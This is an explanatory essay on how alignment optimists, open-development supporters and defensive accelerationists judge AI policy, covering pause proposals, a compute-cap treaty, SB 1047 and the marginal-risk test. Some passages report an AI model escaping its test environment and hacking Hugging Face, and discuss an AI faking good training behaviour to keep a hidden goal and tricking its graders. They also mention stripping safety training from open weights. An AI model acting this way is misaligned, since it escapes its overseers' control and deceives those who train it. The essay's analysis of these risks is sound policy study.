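# What counts as adequate AI policy for optimists, defensive accelerationists and supporters of open development

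## What it means to call AI policy adequate

AI policy consists of the laws, treaties, company commitments and public programs meant to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of the argument about it since 2023 has been about what a good enough response to AI would look like, a question that comes before the merits of any particular bill. People who expect AI to escape human control tend to think governments must be able to stop or slow the most capable systems. Others judge policy by whether society can absorb shocks, whether protective technology stays ahead of harmful technology, or whether many people can build and inspect AI.

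No policy is adequate in itself. It is adequate against some threat and for the sake of some goal. Take a rule that a government laboratory must test each new AI model before its developer may sell it. The rule helps against a product that gives dangerous medical advice. It does nothing about a model that causes harm inside the developer's own network before any sale, and it may strengthen the largest companies, which can best afford the wait. Goals matter too. Someone who wants new medicines quickly will count each month of testing as a loss, while someone who wants the chance of human extinction as close to zero as possible will hardly mind. The test by which a camp judges society's response is its standard of adequacy, or standard for short. (A benchmark, in AI, is a test of models.)

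Suppose a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can find security holes in hospital software. Its developer keeps the trained parameters private and sells access. Eight months later, another company matches that ability with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Those eight months are the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which hospitals can repair their software. The open release's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what people could already do, which is low if criminals could already buy tools that find the same holes. The offense-defense balance is whether the capability helps intruders more than it helps the people repairing the software, and it may differ between software and biology.

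Some writers care less about invention than about diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, because a repair tool that no hospital installs protects nobody. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Electricity's productivity benefits did not show up in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners rebuilt their factories around it. Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt. Offline copies of patient records give a hospital some resilience, whoever or whatever attacks it.

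Nonproliferation is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips or a ban on open-weight models. Open development is the opposing view that AI should be built so that many parties can use, inspect and change it. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's program for speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power. In the hospital case, d/acc might mean paying for repair tools that any clinic could run on its own machines.

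### Four dangers

In an accident, a system fails without anyone intending harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in internal tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already identified. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases.

In misuse, someone intends the harm. An attacker who wants an employee's password may have a model scan social media for personal details and then write a friendly, persuasive email. Each step is innocent on its own, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

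Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control against human wishes. People usually fear that misalignment, in which an AI acts against the intent of its developer or user, would cause it, but misalignment is far more common than takeover would be. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). People could still investigate this misaligned behavior and respond to it, which they could not do after a takeover.

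Concentration of power is the danger that a few companies, states or people gain lasting dominance through control of AI. This can happen even if the AI works exactly as its owners intend. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if a private company built an obedient superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental work) under present conditions, one to ten people would control it.

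A policy that reduces one danger can increase another. If governments license three companies to build frontier models, inspectors have only three places to watch for signs of takeover, but the licenses also protect those companies' hold on the technology. If everyone can download the best models, no company has that hold, but inspectors can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### The demand for a halt

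The other camps developed their standards largely in reply to the demand that society be able to halt or slow frontier development until somebody has shown it to be safe. The best-known early statement of this demand is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

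That phrase puts the burden of proof on the developer and sets a very high bar, borrowed from criminal trials. The letter's footnote cites a much weaker precedent, a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A car meets that standard, but it is not obvious that anything meets the letter's. The signatories also wanted new regulators, liability for harm and institutions to cope with economic disruption, so even they did not treat a pause as the whole policy. The six-month pause was meant to be a start, but it did not happen.

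By 2025 the demand no longer had a time limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the autumn of that year, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then drafted a treaty to put a halt into practice. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but outside monitored facilities nobody could gather more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

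The most contentious part is a ban on some research, included because a cap on computation alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. The drafters cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 3 × 10²³ next year and, after a little more than four years, less than 10²², where no approval or monitoring applies. The drafters add that a single invention can bring two years of this progress at once, with little warning.

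Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. Their possible conditions for lifting it include a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue what people intend) with years of successes, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They suggest that leaders might also want answers to unemployment and concentration of power first. They concede that the treaty would forgo benefits, surrender the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course would. They also concede that the political will does not exist.

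A milder version appeared in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thinks this distinction made so many signatures possible, since people can support building the tools without agreeing on when to use them. Among the critics, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The treaty's drafters see that as a reason to make a halt global. They estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

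### Four questions that largely fix a standard

Estimates of the danger from AI differ both in size and in what they measure. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes experts as divided between a 2–20% chance and a more than 90% chance that AI destroys civilization. The treaty's drafters consider even 10% decisive, because no other industry is allowed to run a risk remotely that large. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could include a war or a plague that people start with AI's help. In a 2023 survey of researchers, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Neither figure is a probability of takeover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,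 Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also objects to treating the risk as fixed, since it depends on what AI developers and governments do. If he is right, any estimate of the risk includes an assumption about policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor think defenses can mostly work against capable attackers, and that they belong downstream of the model, in email filters, browser protections and screening of orders for biological materials. The treaty drafters think some technologies permanently favor the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, the drafters expect a period when AI can already attack critical systems that defenders haven't finished hardening. The two positions are closer on software than they look, since both accept that AI can help defenders repair it. They differ over whether the repairs will come in time.

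Almost everyone in this debate dislikes concentrated power, but they draw opposite conclusions about AI. Some are more afraid of power held by companies in a race, and others of power held by a state with the authority to end that race. The treaty's drafters want to prevent superintelligence partly because its owners might rule everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor want competition and wide availability. They warn that when many applications rely on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

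The last question is how much time there is before AI becomes dangerous enough to matter, and how much time safety work needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects over decades, because organizations change slowly. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up all later progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal between countries is probably necessary. Someone who thinks the safety work is nearly done can consider a much weaker policy adequate.

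A person's answers to these questions mostly determine which policies they will call adequate. Someone who thinks takeover is likely, defenses are weak and time is short will call any policy inadequate if it cannot stop development. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely and defenses are sound will see the same halt as a damaging measure that hands power to a few licensed companies. Someone who takes takeover seriously but trusts central control no more than runaway machines has to hope that defenses can work. The standard also depends partly on values. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and people with quite different estimates of the danger could accept that principle.

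### The camps

Optimists about alignment expect ordinary engineering to keep AI doing what people want, and ask whether policy lets that engineering proceed. Supporters of open development ask whether many parties can use, inspect and change AI. Defensive accelerationists ask whether protective technology is advancing faster than harmful technology without central control. Those who see AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, ask whether institutions can adapt to it and put it to good use. Others, including some people inside the AI companies, want the most careful developer to stay ahead long enough to make the technology safe.

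People move between these positions and hold several at once. Scher and colleagues list Buterin's program among the proposed answers to the extinction risk that worries them, though they judge it insufficient. Anthropic endorsed the pacing letter and, in the same month, declared that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog. The Next Web reported that Meta joined Nvidia and Microsoft in supporting a letter in favor of open weights only days before the pacing letter appeared. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the talk from rival laboratories was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". On the same day, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the pacing letter, commenting that AI would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks".

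## 2023–2024: Optimism about alignment and the case for open models

People who argued against a halt in 2023 tended to argue either that AI would be fairly easy to control or that it should be open for anyone to use, inspect and change. Their opponents often treated these as the same argument. Plenty of people believed both, but neither belief implies the other. A model that reliably does what its user wants may still be dangerous to release openly, because it would also help a user who wants to break into a hospital's network. And someone can think AI is quite dangerous and still want it open, because they trust the few companies that would otherwise own it even less.

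### "AI is easy to control"

The best-known argument for the first view is "AI is easy to control", a November 2023 essay by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. According to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a critical reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), Belrose and Pope put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering".

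Belrose and Pope start by comparing AI developers with parents. Parents can't see or edit what goes on in a child's brain, so they have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably decent. AI developers are much better placed, because they can read and change every number in a neural network. Belrose and Pope call such a system a "white box".

The argument then turns to gradient descent, the standard training method. A program measures how far the network's output falls short of what the trainers want, computes how to change each of the network's billions of weights (its adjustable numbers) to do better, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats. Any part of the network devoted to a secret plan to kill people would do nothing to improve the output, so training should dismantle it and put the circuitry to better use. Belrose had made the same point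 two months earlier in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), where she called gradient descent "almost impossible to trick".

AI is also convenient to study, because an experimenter can test a model, wipe its memory, change one thing and test it again, which no psychologist can do with a person. Belrose and Pope conclude that control over AI should improve faster than control over people. They don't count jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, as evidence against this, since a jailbreak is also a way for a person to control an AI.

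Belrose and Pope also think human values are easy to learn. Children pick up these values within a few years, so the values can't be very complicated, and language models could already judge complex moral questions in 2023. The two argue that an AI that learns morality before it becomes powerful will want to help people keep it moral. Each generation of controllable AI can also help control the next, and they expect that this can go on indefinitely.

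The claim about secret plans drew the sharpest technical objection. In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Mikhail Samin (2023) imagines an AI that wants something unrelated to people but understands that it must score well in training to get it later. This AI would score as well as one that sincerely wants to help. Because gradient descent responds only to the score, it would improve the AI's performance without changing its goal. Belrose expects otherwise because gradient descent favors the simplest solution that performs well, and a secret plan adds complexity. They disagree about how networks acquire goals, and nobody had much direct evidence about that in 2023.

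In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay, including the advantages of white-box access. But he worried that what looks good to the people grading an AI can differ from what they actually want. If getting the thumbs-up button pressed and making the user happy always go together in training, an AI could learn to pursue either one. He also thought the problem might appear suddenly, because training can reward tricking the graders only once the model is smart enough to do it well.

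Marks guessed that his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope was about each generation of AI controlling the next. Suppose there are ten handovers between today's models and very powerful ones, and that a failure at any of them is permanent and independent of the others. If each handover is 99% reliable, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. To keep the total risk at 1%, each handover has to be about 99.9% reliable. This would be much easier if people could notice and repair failures, as Belrose expects them to. But Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the same post, pointed out that safeguards that only stop an AI from causing a catastrophe while people use it for research may not give them a successor they can trust. Greenblatt suggested a risk of around 15% even from AI with human-level abilities, because people would want to run enormous numbers of copies at high speed.

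Byrnes argued that 1% would be too low even if control had an easy technical solution, because people might not use it. He expected that someone who wanted to win a war or make a lot of money would decide that the best way was to build an AI that strongly pursues the same goal. Others would do it just to see what happens. He also thought the essay applied only to systems trained like the language models of 2023, while he expected powerful AI to work more like a brain and keep learning as it runs. Belrose disagreed, replying that her arguments covered almost any AI whose developers can directly optimize its internals, and that experimenters could include the continued learning in their tests. That may be right, but it doesn't address people who choose to build dangerous AI. Justifying the 1% requires some further reason to think that such people will be few or weak.

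### The policy Belrose drew from it

Belrose opposed a pause because she thought alignment improves through a feedback loop, in which researchers observe how an AI behaves, apply a correction and check the result. A pause would limit them to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She compared this with the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and, in her view, produced mostly misleading theory.

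Her other worry was a "fast takeoff", in which one AI or a handful of them suddenly become far more capable than the rest. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from this scenario, because it leaves no time for the feedback loop. A pause in training could cause a fast takeoff if chips kept improving in the meantime. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years, which would multiply it by 16 in ten years and by 256 in twenty. Developers could use the whole increase at once when the pause ended.

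A treaty that also limits who may gather chips, like the one MIRI later drafted, would reduce this problem. Belrose had already objected to any such treaty because she doubted that governments would agree to a global pause and thought that enforcing one would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. She also argued that a pause in only some countries would send research to places with looser rules. Pope, who was less categorical about regulation, wrote that a pause affecting all the leading laboratories equally would probably spread power, since others could catch up, while one affecting only half of them would let the other half pull ahead.

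By this standard, policy is adequate if researchers can keep testing and correcting the newest models and progress stays gradual enough for them to do so. Either condition can fail, and by 2026 there was some evidence about each.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, says that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had not discovered. Only the second claim would support Belrose and Pope, because it is about what the models are disposed to do, while the first is about what they could do without anyone noticing.

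The independent evaluator METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

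None of this shows that the models were secretly misaligned, or that the 1% estimate is wrong. But Belrose and Pope expected control to get easier as research accumulated, and nearly three years later outside evaluators were still reassured mostly by what the models couldn't do. That reassurance weakens as models improve. The misconduct of AI agents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, is also hard to reconcile with the idea that control is easy. People did catch it and could respond, though, which is how Belrose's feedback loop is supposed to work.

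The evidence on gradual progress is less direct. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. People most often expect a fast takeoff to come from automated research, so Belrose's own argument gives a reason to take that warning seriously.

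### Andreessen's argument from growth

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reached much the same policy with a different argument. He published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, four months after his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In the manifesto, he argues that technology and free markets produce growth, and that growth produces nearly everything else people want. He writes that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he regards as enemies. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) is fairly typical of the critical response.

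Belrose and Pope offer a mechanism that experiments could in principle disprove. Andreessen says little about mechanisms. In the June essay he calls it a category error to think that AI might decide to kill people, because AI is mathematics and code and doesn't want anything. This argument doesn't settle much, since a program can pursue a goal effectively whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

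Andreessen's point about lost lives is serious, but it can't replace an estimate of the risk. Roughly 60 million people die each year. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A one-year delay that removed that risk entirely would therefore be worth having even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death in that year. Andreessen can avoid this conclusion only if the risk is well below 1% or if, as Belrose argues, a delay wouldn't reduce it.

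In the June essay Andreessen also asked governments to let open-source AI spread freely and not to let large AI companies use regulation to shut out competitors. He based this case partly on the benefits of competition, and others made it much more fully.

### The case for open development

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness on October 31, 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain. They acknowledged that people can abuse open models or deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary ones. They called the idea that only tight, proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They argued that openness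 would let independent researchers study the risks, help regulators monitor large systems, and let new developers enter the field. They also warned that hurried regulation could concentrate power.

LeCun's own argument was more political. He expected that people would soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and thought that a few companies on the American West Coast should not decide what those assistants say. He compared the need for many assistants with the need for a diverse press. With open platforms, people in Senegal or Indonesia can adapt a model to their own languages and values without asking permission. LeCun also accused the heads of rival laboratories of spreading fear that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

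LeCun's low estimate of the danger makes this position easier to hold. He believed that language models didn't understand the physical world and couldn't plan, and that engineers would build safety into better designs as they developed them. His view has changed little. He now runs his own company, AMI Labs, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

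Mark Zuckerberg made the business case for open models in a July 2024 letter accompanying the release of Llama 3.1, then among the most capable open-weight models. He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that outcompeted the closed versions of Unix. He argued that companies want to train a model on their own data without sending that data to a supplier, and that they don't want a supplier who can change the terms or withdraw the product. After dealing with Apple's control over what Meta may build on phones, Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform. And since Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models, giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI.

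In the letter, Zuckerberg expected open models to cause fewer accidents because more people examine them. On misuse, he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold off criminals who have less. That assumes computing power favors defenders, which may be true for spam but is much less obvious for a pathogen, where one successful attack can be enough. On China, he thought a determined state could still steal closed American models, which fit on a portable drive, so closing them would mainly deprive American universities and small companies of access.

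Together, these arguments imply that policy is adequate for supporters of open development if many parties can build with capable AI, outsiders can inspect it, and no company controls access. An open-weight release only partly meets this standard. Outsiders can run experiments on the weights, but they usually can't see the training data. The Llama license also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Most importantly, thousands of people can adapt an open-weight model, but only a few companies can afford to train one, so the supply of new models depends on those companies continuing to give them away.

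Meta shows how uncertain that is. Even in 2024, Zuckerberg said he would not release a model if he thought doing so was irresponsible, and in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. In April 2026 Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, but in July it supported the industry letter in favor of open weights. Meta now seems to believe that companies should be free to release their weights, but it has not promised to release its own.

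### The marginal-risk test

By early 2024, critics of open models could list terrible things people might do with them, and supporters could list useful ones. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tried to make the dispute more precise in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks.) They argued that the debate should focus on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what already exists from closed models, search engines and ordinary software.

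The test has six steps, and one of its examples is the use of AI to find security holes in software. An analyst first identifies who would attack, what they would attack and how the model would help. A criminal who scans a hospital's software for a way in is a different threat from a foreign intelligence service with its own experts.

The second step is to estimate the risk without open models. Attackers already had free tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes, which often reveals a flaw. The third step is to look at existing defenses. Software companies run the same tools on their own products, pay outsiders who report flaws, and release fixes.

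The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model adds risk only if it finds flaws that the criminal's other tools would miss, or makes finding flaws so much easier that more criminals try. There was little evidence of either in early 2024. The fifth step is to ask how easily society can defend against any new risk. In this case, defenders can run the same model on their own code before they publish it. The last step is to state the assumptions. The conclusion here assumes that defenders use the models and that hospitals install the repairs, which many do slowly.

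The test does not always favor openness. Open image models had made it much easier to produce fake sexual images of real people, and Kapoor and colleagues considered that marginal risk real. Victims also have no remedy comparable to a software patch. The researchers concluded that existing studies were too weak to establish the marginal risk of several other kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

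That finding is less reassuring than supporters of open models sometimes made it sound, since a lack of strong evidence of harm doesn't show that the harm is small. The test can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If each new model makes some crime 5% easier than the model before it, every release passes because 5% is small, but after ten releases the crime is about 63% easier (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). An analyst can avoid this by comparing each model with what was available at a fixed earlier date, but then has to explain why risk that already exists should count against a new model.

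The US government largely adopted this way of thinking. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to study powerful models with widely available weights. In July 2024 NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting them or to rule out ever doing so. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks and capabilities, evaluate it against thresholds, and keep the ability to restrict future releases if the evidence justified it. Supporters of open models welcomed the report as a victory. It was one for the time being, but their freedom to publish would now depend on what the next models could do and on the government's ability to measure it.

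### California's SB 1047

Meanwhile, California legislators were deciding whether to act before such evidence existed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. If someone else modified a covered model, the original developer stayed responsible unless the modification cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

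A developer of a covered model would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model from theft, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut the model down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules, and employees who reported problems would have had legal protection.

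Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered the bill modest. The largest companies had already promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, and the bill would have made such promises enforceable. The cost threshold exempted startups and universities. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, fell below the computation threshold. After getting many of the changes it had requested, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

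Opponents of the bill included Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, as well as academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Some objected to a single state making rules for a national industry. Andrew Ng argued that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb. Nobody expects the motor's maker to guarantee that it will never be used in a bomb. Defenders of the bill fairly replied that an AI model, unlike a motor, could help its user design the rest of the bomb.

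The argument about open models was harder to dismiss. The bill did not formally distinguish between open and closed models, but its duty of care would have affected them differently. A company that sells access can watch for suspicious requests and block the customer, but one that has published its weights can do neither. It has to take all its precautions before release and foresee what strangers will do with the model for less than $10 million. Wiener narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. That removed an impossible demand, but developers still feared liability for what others did with copies they no longer controlled.

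The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not say that California should wait for a catastrophe before acting.

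DeepSeek-R1, which appeared less than four months later, supported part of his reasoning because it took roughly a twenty-fifth of the computation needed for the bill to cover it. The bill's supporters could reply that new abilities usually appear first in the most expensive models, so the threshold would still have caught the first dangerous model. That is a reasonable defense of the threshold as an early warning, but the threshold would do little about cheaper copies that follow within months. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

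### A release cannot be recalled

A company that sells access to a model can switch it off if it turns out to help people make weapons. Once the weights are public, nobody can delete every copy. Safety training doesn't prevent this misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove it with further training. Researchers at Palisade Research did this to a version of Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI that, for these reasons, some highly capable models might soon be too risky to release openly, and that developers could get many of the benefits by giving selected researchers access instead.

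Supporters of open development reply in part that closed models can be leaked too. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of the first LLaMA about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Supporters also regard the permanence of an open release as one of its main benefits. A clinic that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or comes under political pressure. Access limited to selected researchers doesn't provide that security, because whoever selects them can also revoke their access.

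Both sides agree that releasing a model's weights is permanent, but they disagree about whether people can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one before its release. When the marginal risk is small and well understood, permanence matters little. A developer can also sell access to a model for some months, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later, which has become more practical now that open models trail closed ones by months. This would catch many problems, but not an ability that appears only after someone retrains the model or connects it to better tools. The evaluators who had judged the model safe would then be unable to act on what they had learned.

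## 2023–January 2025: Defensive acceleration

If nobody can recall a released model, safety depends partly on how well people can protect themselves from what others do with it. Vitalik Buterin built a political program around such protection in "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and much of his dislike of delay, but he doubted that the pursuit of profit would steer technology well. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty, and solar panels got cheap because worry about the climate kept engineers and governments working on them for decades. He also thought AI might be a new kind of mind that could displace people, rather than just another tool.

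The name d/acc is a play on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an older idea of speeding up protective technologies and discouraging dangerous ones.

### Mountains and steppes

Buterin argues that free and decentralized societies do best where defense is easy. His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power and many people don't know who the president is. It could stay decentralized partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. On the Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy, people had to conquer or be conquered. A small community in such a place needs a strong protector, who tends to end up in charge.

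Buterin thinks new technology can make places easier to defend, as the Alps do for Switzerland. But easy defense protects whatever government is already there, including a repressive one like that of North Korea, which is also mountainous. Because it matters who holds the defenses, Buterin wants ones that households, towns and small countries can use without relying on a central authority.

He thinks AI makes this urgent because it removes limits that used to restrain rulers. An emperor couldn't watch every village, and a dictator needed soldiers willing to obey. OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees in 2023, and Buterin feared that AI would similarly let 500 people, or even five, control a country. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that Russian police already let some protests go ahead, identify the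 participants with cameras and facial recognition, and come for them days or months later.

### Four kinds of defense

Physical defense includes weapons such as missile interceptors, but Buterin is wary of these because enthusiasm for them requires trusting the strongest army to stay on the right side. He prefers equipment that keeps people alive when large systems fail. Starlink, a satellite internet service, helped keep Ukraine online during the war, and he would like an equivalent for electricity, with independent solar power in every village. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so this kind of independence could save many people, and solar panels are hard to use as weapons. Starlink fits his program less well because one company controls it.

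In biology, one of Buterin's favorite technologies is clean indoor air. Filters or ultraviolet light might clear a typical virus particle from a room in a minute instead of an hour. If each infected person would otherwise pass an airborne virus to 18 others, he guesses that this could cut the number to nine or less. An outbreak shrinks only when the number is below one, so at nine, vaccines, tests and masks would still have to prevent more than eight of every nine remaining infections. But filters work even against airborne diseases nobody has identified yet, and they don't require anyone to obey an order.

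Buterin uses "cyber defense" to mean defense against attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is. One of his tools for it is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A website could use these proofs to block bots without learning its visitors' names. A visitor's phone would use the digital signature in a passport to prove that the visitor is a citizen of some country, without revealing which citizen. The proof would also produce an identifier that stays the same if the visitor tries again, so one person couldn't pose as many.

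He uses "info defense" for scams and falsehoods, where people often disagree about who is attacking whom. His model is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users write corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. In a simple majority vote, the larger political faction would win. Instead, a program estimates two numbers for each user and two for each note, chosen so that they predict the ratings as well as possible:

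rating ≈ user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

Polarity is positive at one end of the political spectrum and negative at the other. If only right-leaning users like a note, the program attributes their ratings to polarity and keeps the note's helpfulness score low. It gives a high score to notes that users at both ends like, because polarity can't explain those ratings, and X displays them. Buterin looked through the notes that scored highest and found useful corrections, including one to the novelist Stephen King, who had given a monthly number of COVID deaths as a daily one. He also acknowledged that notes about the war in Gaza sometimes appeared a day late, after people had made up their minds.

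### Dropping one part at a time

Buterin returned to the program in *d/acc* (January 2025), where he explains it by asking what happens to people who accept only two of its three main parts.

Someone who drops the defensive part wants to accelerate everything and spread it widely. Buterin thinks many supporters of decentralized AI come close to this position. Their approach may prevent any particular group from imposing a dictatorship, but as long as attack is easier than defense, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes over permanently.

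He also doubts that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. If two AIs both double in capability every year and one starts 10% ahead, it stays 10% ahead. But AIs that help improve themselves might improve faster as they become more capable. If each one's rate of improvement is proportional to the square of its capability, then by the time the weaker AI has improved tenfold, the stronger one is 11 times as capable as the weaker. Buterin had seen a milder version of this problem in Ethereum, whose community wants no single program to run most of the network. The leading program's share fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it.

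Dropping decentralization means trusting a central authority with everyone's safety, and Buterin objects that the authority can itself be the source of the danger. He points out that research funded by several governments may have caused the COVID pandemic, though its origin remains unsettled, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne.

Someone who drops acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and has to hope that nobody cheats. Buterin grants that restraint can work for a long time, as it has so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't expect it to work forever.

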